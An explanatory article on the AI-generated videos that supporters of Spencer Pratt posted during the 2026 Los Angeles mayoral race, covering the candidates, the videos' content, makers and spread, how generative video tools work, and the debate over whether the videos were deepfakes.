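# The AI-generated videos supporting Spencer Pratt in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race

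## The 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race and its candidates

In May 2026, a few weeks before the June primary for mayor of Los Angeles, supporters of Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate and former reality television star, posted AI-generated videos that cast him as Batman and Luke Skywalker and his opponents as villains. Pratt reposted the videos, which drew millions of views. Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida, called the Batman video "maybe the best political ad of the year". Critics, including the political consultant Mike Murphy, called the videos deepfakes and objected that they carried no AI label and that nobody knew who was paying for them. Pratt finished third in the primary, which ended his candidacy. In November, city council member Nithya Raman beat the incumbent, Karen Bass.

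### The candidates

The Los Angeles City Clerk's *Primary Nominating Election Certified List of Candidates* (2026) lists fourteen candidates, including a pastor, a musician and a streamer. Only Bass, Raman and Pratt appeared in the televised debate in May, and together they received almost 90% of the vote.

Karen Bass, a Democrat, served six terms in Congress before she was elected mayor of Los Angeles in 2022, becoming the first Black woman to hold the office. Most of her party's establishment backed her for a second term. *LA lost more people than any American county last year* (Blood, 2026) lists former Vice President Kamala Harris, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and the city's powerful labour unions among her supporters. She was still a weak incumbent, mainly because of a fire.

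The Palisades Fire broke out on January 7, 2025, in a wealthy coastal neighbourhood. It killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of homes, and Blood called it the most destructive wildfire in the city's history. Bass was in Ghana that day as part of a presidential delegation. The trip looked bad, especially because she had earlier said, according to Semafor, that she "would not travel internationally" as mayor. Critics later accused her administration of watering down the fire department's report on its response, which she denies. More than a year after the fire, some residents still thought rebuilding was too slow.

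Her record on other matters was better than her reputation. Homelessness had fallen, and the city had fewer homicides in 2025 than in any year since the 1960s. But tents and rusting motorhomes still lined many streets, rents were high, and Hollywood jobs had been leaving for cheaper places for years. Semafor concluded that the public mood did not match the statistics. That mismatch was an opportunity for a challenger, especially one whose supporters shared images of a ruined city.

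Nithya Raman challenged Bass from the left. An urban planner born in India, she won her council seat in 2020 with the support of the Democratic Socialists of America, a left-wing organisation whose candidates usually run as Democrats. She had been an ally of the mayor and had endorsed her for re-election before entering the race herself in February 2026, hours before the filing deadline. Her campaign promised to reduce inequality, build more housing and revive the entertainment industry.

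Pratt, the outsider in the race, became known in 2007 on "The Hills", a reality series about young women in Southern California, as the boyfriend of cast member Heidi Montag, whom he later married. The programme presented him as the man who broke up Montag's friendship with her roommate, and he made a long career out of being disliked. The subtitle of his 2026 memoir includes the words "Confessions from a Reality TV Villain". When he ran, he and Montag each had more than a million followers on social media, an audience few first-time candidates for city office can match. He cited his 2013 political science degree from the University of Southern California as evidence that he could run a city.

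Pratt entered politics because of the fire, which destroyed his house. He joined other owners in suing the city and its water and power department, and then spent much of 2025 attacking the officials he blamed. He announced his candidacy on the first anniversary of the fire. His programme extended well beyond the fire and included more police, an end to homeless encampments, and criminal investigations of the nonprofit organisations that serve people living on the streets. *Los Angeles may have its own Zohran* (Cooper, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm the adult in the room." The article's title compares him to Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist who had won New York's mayoral election the year before.

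In late April, about a week before the AI-generated videos took off, Pratt released a conventionally filmed advertisement that misled viewers on a point of fact. He stood in the pleasant neighbourhoods where Bass and Raman live, and then beside an Airstream trailer on his burnt lot, where he said he was living. He later told the gossip site TMZ that he had never lived in the trailer.

### The rules, and why a Republican was a long shot

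The election was formally nonpartisan. The city's certified list of candidates gives their occupations but not their parties. It describes Bass as "Mayor, City of Los Angeles", Raman as "Councilmember/Urban Planner" and Pratt as "Community Advocate". Voters could still find out that Pratt was a registered Republican, but he played it down. In the May debate he denied belonging to MAGA, President Donald Trump's movement, though Trump said he had heard Pratt was "a big MAGA person".

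Los Angeles elects its mayor in up to two rounds. All the candidates first compete in a top-two primary, which was held on June 2 in 2026. A candidate who gets more than half of the votes wins without a runoff. Otherwise, as Fox LA's *Los Angeles mayor election results* (2026) explains, the top two candidates meet in a runoff, which was held on November 3. Candidates advance regardless of party, so the runoff can be between two Democrats, as it was in 2026.

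These rules made the first round much easier for Pratt than the runoff, where he would have needed more than half the vote. With fourteen candidates in the first round, roughly a quarter to a third of the vote could be enough for second place. A Republican with a loyal following could hope for that while several Democrats competed for the other voters.

Pratt, a Republican, had little prospect of winning in Los Angeles. About 70% of the city's voters chose Kamala Harris for president in 2024. Republicans made up less than 15% of registered voters and had not won the mayor's office since 1997. The election calendar had also become less favorable to them. Until 2022, Los Angeles held its mayoral elections in odd years, when few people voted and the electorate leaned further right than the city as a whole. In the first mayoral election on the new schedule, in 2022, Rick Caruso, a property developer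 and former Republican, spent $100 million running against Bass and lost by ten points. Michael Trujillo, a Democratic strategist, thought Pratt's campaign was creative and well placed to survive the primary, but told Cooper that it would run into "a big math problem" after that.

Some of Bass's allies seem to have concluded that Pratt would be an easier opponent for her in November than Raman. In May, a group of unions paid for advertisements that attacked Pratt in terms that, Cooper observed, looked designed to make Republicans like him more. More Republican votes for Pratt would push Raman into third place and leave Bass to face him in November. Raman accused the mayor of boosting Pratt for this purpose. Bass denied it, "not very credibly" in Semafor's judgement.

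Californians vote largely by post, and early voting had begun by the middle of May, so the videos reached people who had ballots at home. Los Angeles County's *Final Official Statement of Votes Cast by Community* (2026) shows that about four in five of the city's ballots came in by mail. Officials keep counting mail ballots for days after the polls close. Pratt was second on election night, and news organisations could not project that Raman had overtaken him until after nearly a week of counting.

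### The main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 7, 2025 | The Palisades Fire breaks out; Pratt loses his house |
| January 7, 2026 | Pratt announces his campaign |
| February 2026 | Raman enters the race |
| About May 5 | The filmmaker Charles Curran posts the Batman video |
| May 6 | Bass, Raman and Pratt meet in a televised debate |
| June 2 | Primary |
| June 8 | News organisations project a runoff between Bass and Raman |
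| June 12 | Pratt concedes |
| November 3 | Runoff |
| November 5 | Bass concedes to Raman |

The Batman video and the debate came within about a day of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The debate went well for Pratt. When the moderators raised a ban on homeless encampments within 500 feet of schools, he and Bass supported it, while Raman, who had voted against such a measure, struggled to explain why. Semafor remarked that the evening gave Pratt good clips with "no AI required".

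The Washington Times (2026) reported that Pratt conceded in a social media video on Friday, June 12, and that he claimed to have a recording that would force one of the two remaining candidates to resign. A Los Angeles Times story carried by the Miami Herald was more cautious, reporting that he "appeared to concede" and then spent most of the three-minute video attacking Bass and Raman and promising to carry on. Raman beat Bass in the runoff. *Mayor Bass Concedes Election to Raman* (2026) noted that she was the first challenger to unseat a Los Angeles mayor since 2005. Her final lead was close to ten points.

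### How one person can make such a video

Curran's videos looked like film trailers, with costumes, crowds and recognisable politicians. A few years earlier, a film of that kind would have needed a crew, but a generative video model replaced most of it. This type of AI system produces moving images, often with sound, from a user's text, pictures or clips.

Most such models use a method called diffusion. Engineers start with an enormous collection of video, much of it paired with written descriptions. Their software covers a clip with random visual noise, like the static on an old television, and has the model estimate the noise. The first estimates are useless, but after each one the software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the next a little better, and it repeats this a vast number of times. The finished model can then create a new clip by starting with only static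 and removing some of the noise at each step.

The user's written request guides each of those steps. If the request describes a man in a black cape on a rooftop at night, the model removes noise in a way that brings the picture closer to footage with similar descriptions. It also processes a clip's frames together rather than one after another, which keeps the cape's shape and the man's face consistent as he moves. Early models did this badly, and people in their videos melted or grew extra fingers. Newer models do it well enough that a casual viewer may notice nothing wrong.

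A written description alone tends to produce a generic man. To get a particular man, the user can add photographs of him, which the model then has to match along with the text. Face-swapping, an older technique, starts from real footage of somebody else. In a common version, a program reduces each frame of a face to a compact record of its pose, expression and lighting, then uses that record to redraw the frame with the target's features. Both methods need pictures of the target, and thousands are available online for a mayor or a television star.

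Voice cloning works in a similar way. Developers train a speech model on recordings of many speakers until it can separate the words from the speaker's voice. From a sample of a new speaker, sometimes only a few seconds long, the model computes a numerical profile of the voice's pitch, timbre and accent. It can then generate speech in that voice from any script. The video maker either matches the lips to the words with another tool or uses one model to generate picture and speech together.

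AI video helps its makers mainly by reducing the time and money lost on a failed shot. On a film set, a failed shot uses up the time of actors, camera operators and everyone else on the payroll. With a video model, it takes a few minutes and a small fee, so one person can generate the same shot twenty times and keep the best version. Generated clips usually last only seconds, which is a serious handicap for a drama but hardly matters for a trailer, since trailers consist of short shots. The maker joins the clips in ordinary editing software, adds music, and can publish the result while the news that prompted it is still fresh. Curran had been making videos about Pratt for nine days when Semafor wrote about him in mid-May and said that nobody who followed famous conservatives on X could avoid them. He described the work as his "Roger Corman dream", after the Hollywood producer known for shooting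 films quickly and cheaply.

The AI model supplies the faces but not the joke, the script or the timing, and Curran was already a filmmaker. Because of the faces, his critics called the videos deepfakes. The word usually means AI-made media that imitates a real person's face or voice, though some writers use it only for media meant to be believed.

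## What the videos showed, who made them and how they spread

Curran posted the Batman video on X on Tuesday, May 5. Swipe File's *Spencer Pratt’s Unofficial AI Campaign Ad Goes Viral* reproduces his message: "LA is worth saving. Vote Spencer Pratt." By early June, journalists had described about a dozen AI-generated videos supporting Pratt, most of them made by either Curran or a former television writer.

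### The Batman video

The 99-second video opens with the Hollywood sign in flames and a socialist militia patrolling the streets, according to *LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt reposts scathing AI-generated ad* (Ede-Osifo, 2026). The militia's uniforms carry the letters DSA, for the Democratic Socialists of America, which supported Raman when she first won her council seat.

One video shows California's leading Democrats dressed in the wigs and fine clothes of the French royal court, holding a banquet in a building that looks like part of Batman's Gotham City. Governor Gavin Newsom eats cake, a reference to the "let them eat cake" remark that legend attributes to Marie Antoinette. Kamala Harris drinks vodka from the bottle. Bass presides from a throne, holding a gavel and made up as Batman's enemy the Joker, with white face paint and a smeared red smile.

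Several of the jokes depend on that week's news. Harris says, "Bass already solved crime. I endorse her." The real Harris had endorsed Bass on Monday, the day before Curran posted the video, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*. Raman appears as a puppet and says, "let's move the drug addicts closer," which fits her vote against banning encampments near schools. The Miami Herald's *Batman, AI and the LA race* (2026) describes the figure pulling her strings as wearing a dark robe with the letters DSA on it.

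Citizens come to the banquet to beg for help. *What Spencer Pratt's AI Videos Tell Us About Future of Election Campaigns* (Sanchez, 2026) describes a mother on her hands and knees who asks Bass to remove the drug users who make the streets unsafe for her children, and a man who lost his home in a wildfire and wants to rebuild. Both pleas reflect Pratt's main complaints about the city, and Pratt was in the same situation as the man. Newsom answers a plea to keep homeless people away from schools with an obscene joke about what he could get for a transgender migrant.

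One of the petitioners looks like the actor Hugh Jackman. TheWrap found the resemblance eerie, and Aaroe, in *Can AI make Spencer Pratt mayor?*, took him for Jackman. Curran may have wanted a celebrity cameo, or he may have asked for a ragged, suffering man and got a film star's face because video models are trained on footage in which film stars are common.

Pratt then arrives in a version of Batman's costume with a crowd of angry residents and beats up the guards. A small boy throws the first tomato at Bass. More tomatoes smudge her face paint, and the banquet becomes a food fight set to Calvin Harris's "Feel So Close". Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, cheers Pratt on from behind a DJ's table, and an imitation of his voice says, "You can do it." Jackson (2026) played that clip on public radio in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*. Bass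 and her friends run from the palace, and the video ends with the words "LA is worth saving".

TheWrap traced the hall to *The Dark Knight Rises*, Christopher Nolan's 2012 Batman film, in which a mob puts the rich of Gotham on trial and Batman comes back to put down the uprising. Curran reversed the plot so that the powerful run the court and Batman starts the uprising. The change suited a candidate who was running against the city's whole political class, and viewers could follow the video without knowing the film.

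Aaroe liked the message but found the pictures tiring, with their glistening surfaces, overly heavy shadows and hall panelling that looked thickly varnished. He described the voices as "a monotone bellow". He expected viewers to tire of the style if campaigns overused it, as they had tired of candidates in plaid shirts petting Labradors.

### Curran's other videos

Curran's next big success was set in the world of *Star Wars*. Pratt is the hero, Luke Skywalker, and races through Los Angeles on a speeder bike in a Jedi's robe. Bass is the villain Darth Vader. Newsom is Vader's master, Emperor Palpatine, and is annoyed that she failed to burn the city to the ground in her first term. The Los Angeles Times article *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* quotes his order to her: "Make sure you finish the job in your second." Bass replies that "the only thing that can stop us is someone telling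 the truth", and that the city is theirs as long as its people have no hope. Pratt and Bass also fight with lightsabers.

The accusation in the *Star Wars* video is more serious than the one in the Batman video. The Democrats at the Batman video's banquet are drunk, greedy and indifferent to the people in front of them, but in the *Star Wars* video they are destroying Los Angeles on purpose. The Los Angeles Times called the story "ultra-conspiratorial". Curran could borrow the accusation from the films, along with the costumes, because the Emperor's side blows up a planet in them.

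By the end of May he had cast Bass as Thanos, the Marvel villain who kills half of all living things. In another of his videos, a mother tells her daughter a bedtime story about a monster named Bassura, who gave the parks to drug addicts and "let them hurt the puppies," according to Washington Monthly (2026).

Unlike the other videos, "Pratt Summer" is cheerful. It is set after Pratt has won, and happy firefighters, police officers and mothers describe how well everything now works. "I'm allowed to arrest criminals now, with handcuffs and everything!" one of them says. Semafor opened its article on the campaign with this video and joked that people no longer had to imagine Los Angeles under Mayor Pratt.

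In one Curran video without costumes, Bass walks down a street while the city burns in the Palisades Fire. In another scene, she passes a homeless encampment as she talks about her accomplishments. Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist at California State University, Long Beach, called the video "over the top" and "shot like a satire" in a Southern California News Group story carried by the Miami Herald. It is still closer to reality than the banquet video, because the fire and the encampments were real and Bass did talk about her accomplishments.

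### The writer, the cartoonists and the campaign

In the pilates video, four women huddle after an exercise class and confess to one another, one at a time, that they are going to vote for Pratt. Damilare Sonoiki, who had written for the television comedies *The Simpsons* and *black-ish*, made it for a series called "You Are Not Alone". It looks nothing like Curran's work, and its joke works without a politician's face or a burning city. The video is aimed at the voters Pratt lacked, people who live among Democrats, are thinking of voting for a Republican and would be embarrassed to admit it.

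Shortly before the primary, Sonoiki published a set of invented endorsements for Bass. A dishevelled person supports her "because I want to keep injecting in public parks", and a man in a smart boardroom says that more homeless people mean more donations for his nonprofit. On June 2, the day of the primary, Sonoiki released "An LA Carol", based on Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. The Ghost of LA Past shows Scrooge a spotless city ten years earlier, and the other ghosts show him a city in ruins.

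A video by a producer who goes by TBC shows Bass in a bare map room lit by naked bulbs, among staff in grey uniforms that Sanchez thought looked communist. Bass complains about the damage that Pratt's AI videos have done to her campaign and admits that the race may be lost, but refuses to give up the office. The Los Angeles Times very probably meant this video when it described a parody of *Downfall*, the 2004 German film about Hitler's last days in his bunker, with Bass as Hitler. People had been putting new subtitles on the film's bunker scene for years, but a generative video model let TBC replace the actors as well.

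"Saca la Bassura" is a cartoon for Spanish-speaking voters. Crowds cheer in the streets as Pratt wheels away a bin containing trash and Mayor Bass. The slogan means "take out the trash", with an extra "s" in *basura* to make a pun on Bass's name. A group called Latinos for Spencer Pratt posted what seems to be the same cartoon, set to a Spanish song on the theme. Pratt had already used the pun himself, writing "Karen Basura" in a post on April 19, more than two weeks before the Batman video. Curran's monster has the same name.

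The campaign itself apparently produced one of the videos, a fake advertisement for Bass. Pratt posted it with the remark that "Karen Bass got FOMO", the fear of missing out, as if the mayor had grown jealous of his videos and ordered one of her own. The Daily Wire's *Spencer Pratt Hijacks Karen Bass Campaign With Savage AI Twist* goes through it scene by scene:

- A man in a truck, who makes his living handing out needles, fears for his job.
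- A man injecting himself on the street objects that Pratt would force him into treatment.
- A mother runs through a park with a crying toddler while two men chase her. It is the only exercise she gets, she says, and Pratt wants to take it away.
- A father stands in front of the burning city with a weeping girl and asks, "Why would you vote for change when everything is fine?" He then tells the girl to smile.

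The last image shows Bass in an intimate embrace with Fidel Castro, the late ruler of Cuba. The slogan, "stay the course with Bass", resembled a line in a real union advertisement against Pratt, which told voters that Los Angeles "needs to stay the course". The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, credited the fake to Pratt himself. Washington Monthly, which is liberal and disliked all the videos, said his campaign appeared to have made it.

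### Charles Curran and his tools

Curran, who also goes by Charlie, was a director before he took up AI. Mugglehead's *AI movie trailers for ‘Titty Killer’ saga pull millions of views* (2026) lists his 2018 documentary *See Know Evil*, about the fashion photographer Davide Sorrenti, and his advertising work for Nike, Google, Marc Jacobs and Tommy Hilfiger. He founded Menace Studio, a production company in Los Angeles.

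Curran began posting short AI films on X in January 2026, the month Pratt announced his campaign. His biggest early success was a film that used LEGO figures to retell the rescue of a serviceman by American special forces in the mountains of Iran, complete with helicopters and a LEGO president. The film, just over a minute long, was spreading on X two days after the rescue and drew millions of views. Pirate Wires (2026), which profiled Curran about a week before the Batman video, quoted a viewer who marvelled at how soon after the rescue the film had appeared.

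Much of his other work was cruder. The "Titty Killer" series consists of trailers for nonexistent horror films about a murderer who pursues large-breasted women. The fifth is set aboard a space station, and one of its characters says the plot could be the work of a 12-year-old boy. Musk replied to that trailer with laughing and fire emojis. Curran also remade the trailer for Melania Trump's film with Miss Piggy in the lead. He had spent about four months finding out what people on X would watch before he made anything for Pratt.

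X pays the owners of popular accounts, and according to Pirate Wires, Curran earned $27,000 this way in two weeks, before the Pratt videos. He could therefore make a good income from short AI films without a client. It is unclear whether he had one in May. CBS News' *AI video featuring LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt sparks debate* reported that he had not disclosed who financed the Batman video.

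Bass's spokesman, Alex Stack, called the videos "AI slop", a disparaging term for cheap, mass-produced AI content. Pirate Wires had already rejected the word for Curran's films, arguing that most new videos involve some AI and that he was a professional who used it to work faster. The defence is fair as far as craft goes, because the Batman video has a script, a structure and jokes that work in sequence, which most mass-produced AI content does not. But the video was also cheap and quick to make, which was part of Stack's complaint.

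TheWrap reports that Curran told The Free Press in an interview that he makes the pictures with Seedance, a generative video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Mugglehead reports that he uses Seedance 2.0 and a second Chinese model, Kling.

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and Hollywood objected almost immediately. Strange (2026) reported that month that users were making videos of fights between Batman and John Wick, or Thanos and Wolverine, with near-perfect likenesses of the actors. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, accused the service of using copyrighted work without permission. Three months later, Curran cast Pratt as Batman and then Bass as Thanos.

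Few published accounts describe Curran's method, and they give little detail. According to one of them, a single sentence in the investment magazine Mugglehead, Curran writes the premise, gives the software precise written requests and edits the results into a trailer. In *LA mayor's race* (Haskell, 2026), Karen North, who teaches digital media at the University of Southern California, guessed that somebody had asked for Pratt "as a hero" and that the AI had then looked for the heroes who best matched his message. A chatbot could suggest Batman, but if Mugglehead's account is right, Curran chose him, along with the cake, the puppet and the tomatoes.

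Other AI filmmakers also start with a script. The French filmmaker Kévin Mendiboure wrote a script, planned the production and made props before he generated any shots for his film *Catacombs*. In Creative Bloq's *How a filmmaker turned a 10-year-old unmakeable movie idea into reality*, he said that the script matters most and the AI "is just a tool". If Curran worked similarly, he would have written the lines for Newsom, Harris and Raman before he used the model.

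Curran has not said in any of this coverage how many hours or attempts the Batman video needed, what he paid for the software, or how he produced the politicians' voices, so it is unclear how much labour was involved. He did not answer an email and messages from Cooper, and his representative declined an interview with the Southern California News Group.

After Pratt's defeat, Curran made AI videos for Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor of California, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Spencer Pratt AI ad creator makes ad for Steve Hilton*. One was titled "The People vs The Machine".

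### From Curran's post to the evening news

Pratt reposted the Batman video to his large following on X the day it appeared, and Jeb Bush praised it there the same day. By Wednesday, May 6, the day of the televised debate, it had 3.6 million views.

*These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign* (Schneid, 2026) reported that on June 3, the day after the primary, the Batman video had more than 5 million views on X and the pilates video had nearly 2 million. Well over half of the Batman video's views on X therefore came within about a day of Curran's post, and the rest came over the next four weeks of news coverage.

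View counts on X don't measure how many people, let alone voters, watched a video, because someone who watches twice can be counted twice. Los Angeles has about 3.8 million inhabitants, including children, so much of the audience for a video with 5 million views must have been elsewhere. The counts also exclude Instagram, TikTok and television. In May, Pratt's conventionally filmed advertisement with the trailer had more than 14 million views on X, more than any of the AI-generated videos he had shared there.

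Musk, who has 240 million followers on X, helped spread Pratt's material by repeatedly reposting and replying to it, according to *Spencer Pratt is 'winning the internet'*, an NPR report republished by Michigan Public. The report also names three prominent conservatives who commented on Pratt's posts and shared them: the activist Laura Loomer and the commentators Ben Shapiro and Benny Johnson. It does not link any of them to a particular video, so their share of the Batman video's 5 million views is unknown. The Daily Wire, which Shapiro co-founded, said in its article on the fake Bass advertisement that "these Pratt ads just keep getting better".

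Mike Bonin, a former Los Angeles city councillor who directs a public affairs institute at California State University, Los Angeles, thought this network was Pratt's real advantage. Left-wing candidates have also done well online, and Bonin cited Zohran Mamdani in New York and Kenneth Mejia, the Los Angeles city controller, who campaigned with his two corgis. But he told NPR that a right-wing candidate joins a system that is already "well-practiced in promoting itself". That system had recently gained a local newspaper, the California Post, which Rupert Murdoch's New York Post launched as a West Coast edition at about the time Pratt entered the race. Bonin said the paper had reinforced the picture of a city in collapse.

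The campaign itself used freelance "clippers", who cut longer recordings into short excerpts for social media, to circulate Pratt's attacks on the city's leaders. These excerpts were real footage, but someone who followed Pratt in May would have seen them in the same feed as the AI videos of Batman and the bedtime monster, often with the same message.

North offered two further explanations for the videos' reach. One was that they turned Pratt's argument into a story so familiar that people could take it in at a glance, which she called "snackable". The other was that TikTok and similar platforms may favour AI-generated material when they choose what to show. She described this as a suspicion among people in the field, and Schneid reported no measurements to support it. The familiar story, Pratt's fame and Musk's help can explain much of the videos' reach even if platforms don't favour AI-generated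 material.

News organisations then brought the videos to people who did not use X. The Guardian had published Ede-Osifo's report by May 6, TheWrap embedded the Batman video in its article, and local television later covered the videos too. Critics also helped spread them. When Bass told CNN that Pratt's social media had taken "a violent turn", supporters immediately clipped the remark and shared it as proof that the videos were working. TBC's map-room video centres on the same joke, showing a mayor who cannot stop talking about AI videos.

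Most of the early praise came from Republicans and conservatives with a national following, many of them outside California. Bush's compliment mattered partly because he came from a political dynasty, had lost the 2016 Republican nomination to Trump and had little in common with the online right. The radio host Buck Sexton announced "a new era of online persuasion". Clay Travis, who founded the sports and commentary site OutKick, called the advertisements "incredible". The novelist Walter Kirn said the videos were the future of political advertising, "ready or not", and that he hoped Pratt would win.

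Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser and once a Hollywood financier, admired Pratt and found the videos entertaining, but thought they were losing their appeal. He told NPR before the primary that, with the AI slop, Pratt was "one inch away from jumping the shark", television slang for when a show tries too hard and starts to lose its audience.

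## Whether the videos were deepfakes

Bannon thought the videos were going stale, while Mike Murphy, a Republican consultant who worked for John McCain and Arnold Schwarzenegger, objected to the whole genre. In 2016 Murphy ran the outside group that spent more than $100 million trying to make Jeb Bush president. Bush praised the Batman video a decade later.

In May, Public, a newsletter founded by the writer Michael Shellenberger, quoted Murphy as calling the videos "catchy" but "100% deep fakes". Murphy said he had never seen a campaign so driven by such videos. He also said that they carried no disclaimer, that they did not officially come from the campaign, and that he was "not sure who's paying for this stuff".

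Whether the videos were deepfakes, whether they needed an AI label, and whether they had to name who paid for them are three separate questions. The last two are matters of campaign law, and Pratt's side might have owed viewers a label or a payer's name even if nobody mistook the videos for real events. Calling the videos deepfakes is a more serious charge because many people hear the word as an accusation of forgery.

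### Two meanings of "deepfake"

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017. According to *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race*, it came from a Reddit user who used open-source face-swapping software to put celebrities' faces on porn performers' bodies. It combines "deep learning", the branch of AI behind the software, with "fake". Within months, people were using it for any AI-generated media that realistically copied somebody's face or voice.

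That is the broad definition; the narrow one also requires that the imitation was meant to be believed. The term's origin supports the broad definition. The Reddit user posted under the name "deepfakes", so his audience knew the clips were fake, but the women in them still had a grievance.

The narrow definition of a deepfake fits what most people fear about elections. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democratic state representative who co-sponsored Michigan's law on AI in campaigns, worried about fakes that would trick voters into thinking a candidate had said or done something they hadn't. Michigan Public reported that the state mostly got over-the-top satire instead, including a video in which a candidate for governor chases Democrats with a tractor.

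Journalists use "deepfake" both for AI-generated videos meant to deceive and for those that are not, sometimes within one article. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) includes a video of a Georgia candidate inflating a hot air balloon with his breath, which was clearly not meant to be believed. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) is about an advertisement in which Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York, drives a subway train, trades stocks and washes a skyscraper's windows. The magazine used "deepfaked" in the headline but wrote that the advertisement was not meant to deceive anyone.

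Caldwell (2026), in the conservative Daily Signal article *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, made a finer distinction, perhaps unintentionally. He used "deepfake" for advertisements in which AI versions of two Democratic candidates read out their own old posts, and "likeness" or "AI-generated image" for depictions of a congressman boxing Donald Trump and a governor burning down a barn.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "realistic", which can describe a face or an event. In Curran's Batman video, Bass's face is realistic despite the paint, but the banquet she presides over is not a realistic event. The video is therefore a deepfake under a definition that requires only a convincing copy of a person, but not under one that requires a convincing record of an event.

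### The argument that the videos misled voters

Public set Murphy's remark beside a run of older warnings. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, argued in 2023 that deepfakes threaten the "trusted information environment" that democracies need. The Brennan Center, a progressive legal institute, called in 2024 for government to protect elections from them. Put together, the remark and the warnings suggest an argument:

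1. The videos use AI to imitate real people.
2. An AI imitation of a real person is a deepfake.
3. Deepfakes mislead voters.
4. So the videos mislead voters.

In the quoted remarks, Murphy called the videos deepfakes and left listeners to infer the rest of the argument, as people who make it usually do.

Curran's big productions imitate Bass, Newsom, Harris and others, but two other videos are not deepfakes under any definition in use. Sonoiki's pilates video shows four invented women and no politician, and the cartoon of Bass in a rubbish bin does not copy anyone's face realistically. Murphy's "100%" was therefore too high.

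The rest of the argument uses "deepfake" in two different senses. Any AI imitation of a real person counts as a deepfake only under the broad definition, but the claim that deepfakes mislead voters is plausible only under the narrow one. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. A consultant working for one of Biden's Democratic rivals had arranged the calls. They were made to be believed, and fakes of that kind tend to mislead people unless they are badly made. This does not show that the man with the hot air balloon would mislead anyone.

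The argument still fails if "deepfake" keeps one meaning throughout. Under the narrow definition, someone must first show that Curran wanted people to believe Pratt had really stormed a palace in a cape. Under the broad definition, the most anyone can say is that some deepfakes mislead voters, so these videos might. That definition also covers many obvious fakes. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, noted that people often used AI in the 2024 election to make images that were "obviously false".

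Several people who followed the race said the videos were not deepfakes, assuming the narrow meaning of the word. Karen North, an academic, told the Southern California News Group, in a story that the Miami Herald carried: "We have to distinguish between AI-generated creative ads versus deepfakes and misinformation." She thought viewers generally recognised the videos as exaggerated satire. Tab Berg, a Republican strategist, told CBS News that the Batman video was "not trying to fool voters". In the same report, Mindy Romero, who founded the nonpartisan Center for Inclusive Democracy, said most voters can generally tell when a viral video is AI-generated. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* said the Pratt videos worked "more like memes than deepfakes", although the outlet's earlier article had called balloon jokes deepfakes.

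Matt Klink, a Republican consultant in Los Angeles, said that anyone who didn't know the Batman and *Star Wars* videos were AI-generated was "pretty clueless to begin with". He also said that a campaign should obviously not run an AI advertisement in which someone says something they never said. Read literally, that rule forbids the videos he was defending, because Harris never said that Bass had "already solved crime" and Newsom never ordered anyone to finish burning the city. Klink must have meant words that a viewer might believe the person had said, which is again the narrow definition of a deepfake.

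None of these people had surveyed viewers, and "generally" allows for exceptions. If one in fifty of the Batman video's 5 million views on X came from someone who thought it was real, that would be 100,000 views. Mark Jablonowski, who runs the progressive advertising firm DSPolitical, complained more generally that such material leaves the public to work out what is real. That is easier with a video of a man in a bat costume than with other campaigns' videos.

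### Easy and hard cases

Four features help to sort the videos: whether viewers can recognise a real person, whether the setting looks like ordinary life, whether the maker invented the words, and how likely an ordinary viewer is to believe the scene happened. The last depends on the other three and is a matter of judgement here, because nobody has shown all the videos to a sample of voters.

| Video | Recognisable person | Realistic setting | Invented words | Likely to be believed |
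|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman video | Yes, several | No | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Bass walking through the fire | Yes | Partly | Apparently | Possibly, in a short excerpt |
| Mock Bass advertisement | In the last image | Partly | Yes, by invented residents | Unlikely, except about who made it |
| Talarico reading his posts | Yes | Yes | A few, among real ones | Yes |
| Ossoff on farmers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
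| Cuomo's advertisement against Mamdani | Yes | Partly | Yes, by invented criminals | Unlikely |

Curran's film of Bass strolling past the flames and the tents is probably the hardest of the videos supporting Pratt to classify. It shows the mayor promoting her record in front of a burning neighbourhood, as an editorial cartoon might, but someone who saw only five seconds of it on a phone might not realise it was satire.

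Meghan Daum, a former Los Angeles Times columnist who had endorsed Pratt, worried that the mock Bass advertisement might be illegal because it put words in the mouths of computer-generated politicians. Published descriptions, however, give nearly all the lines to invented residents. In *AI-generated pro-Spencer Pratt mayoral campaign videos point to a new political reality*, for instance, the father with the weeping girl tells viewers to stick with Bass. The video instead misrepresents its source. Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt trolls Karen Bass with fake attack ad* (2026) described it as designed to look like an attack from her campaign. Pratt's caption when he posted it on May 13 made clear that it was not, but people who saw a copy without the caption would have to work that out from the content, such as Bass embracing Fidel Castro, which a campaign that really wanted to re-elect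 her would not have shown.

The clearest contrast is an advertisement about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, released the 85-second video in March 2026. In it, an AI version of Talarico, in a blazer and open collar, looks into the camera and reads posts on race, religion and transgender issues that the real Talarico wrote years earlier, mostly in 2021. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the AI version murmuring "So true" and beaming in front of a Texas flag.

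Most of the words were Talarico's own, as the committee said in its defence. But Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, pointed out that the figure also admires the posts, with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching", and that there is no evidence Talarico ever said anything like this. The person who defended the advertisement to Dale had no comment on those remarks, which matter because they make Talarico appear to be gloating over his old posts now.

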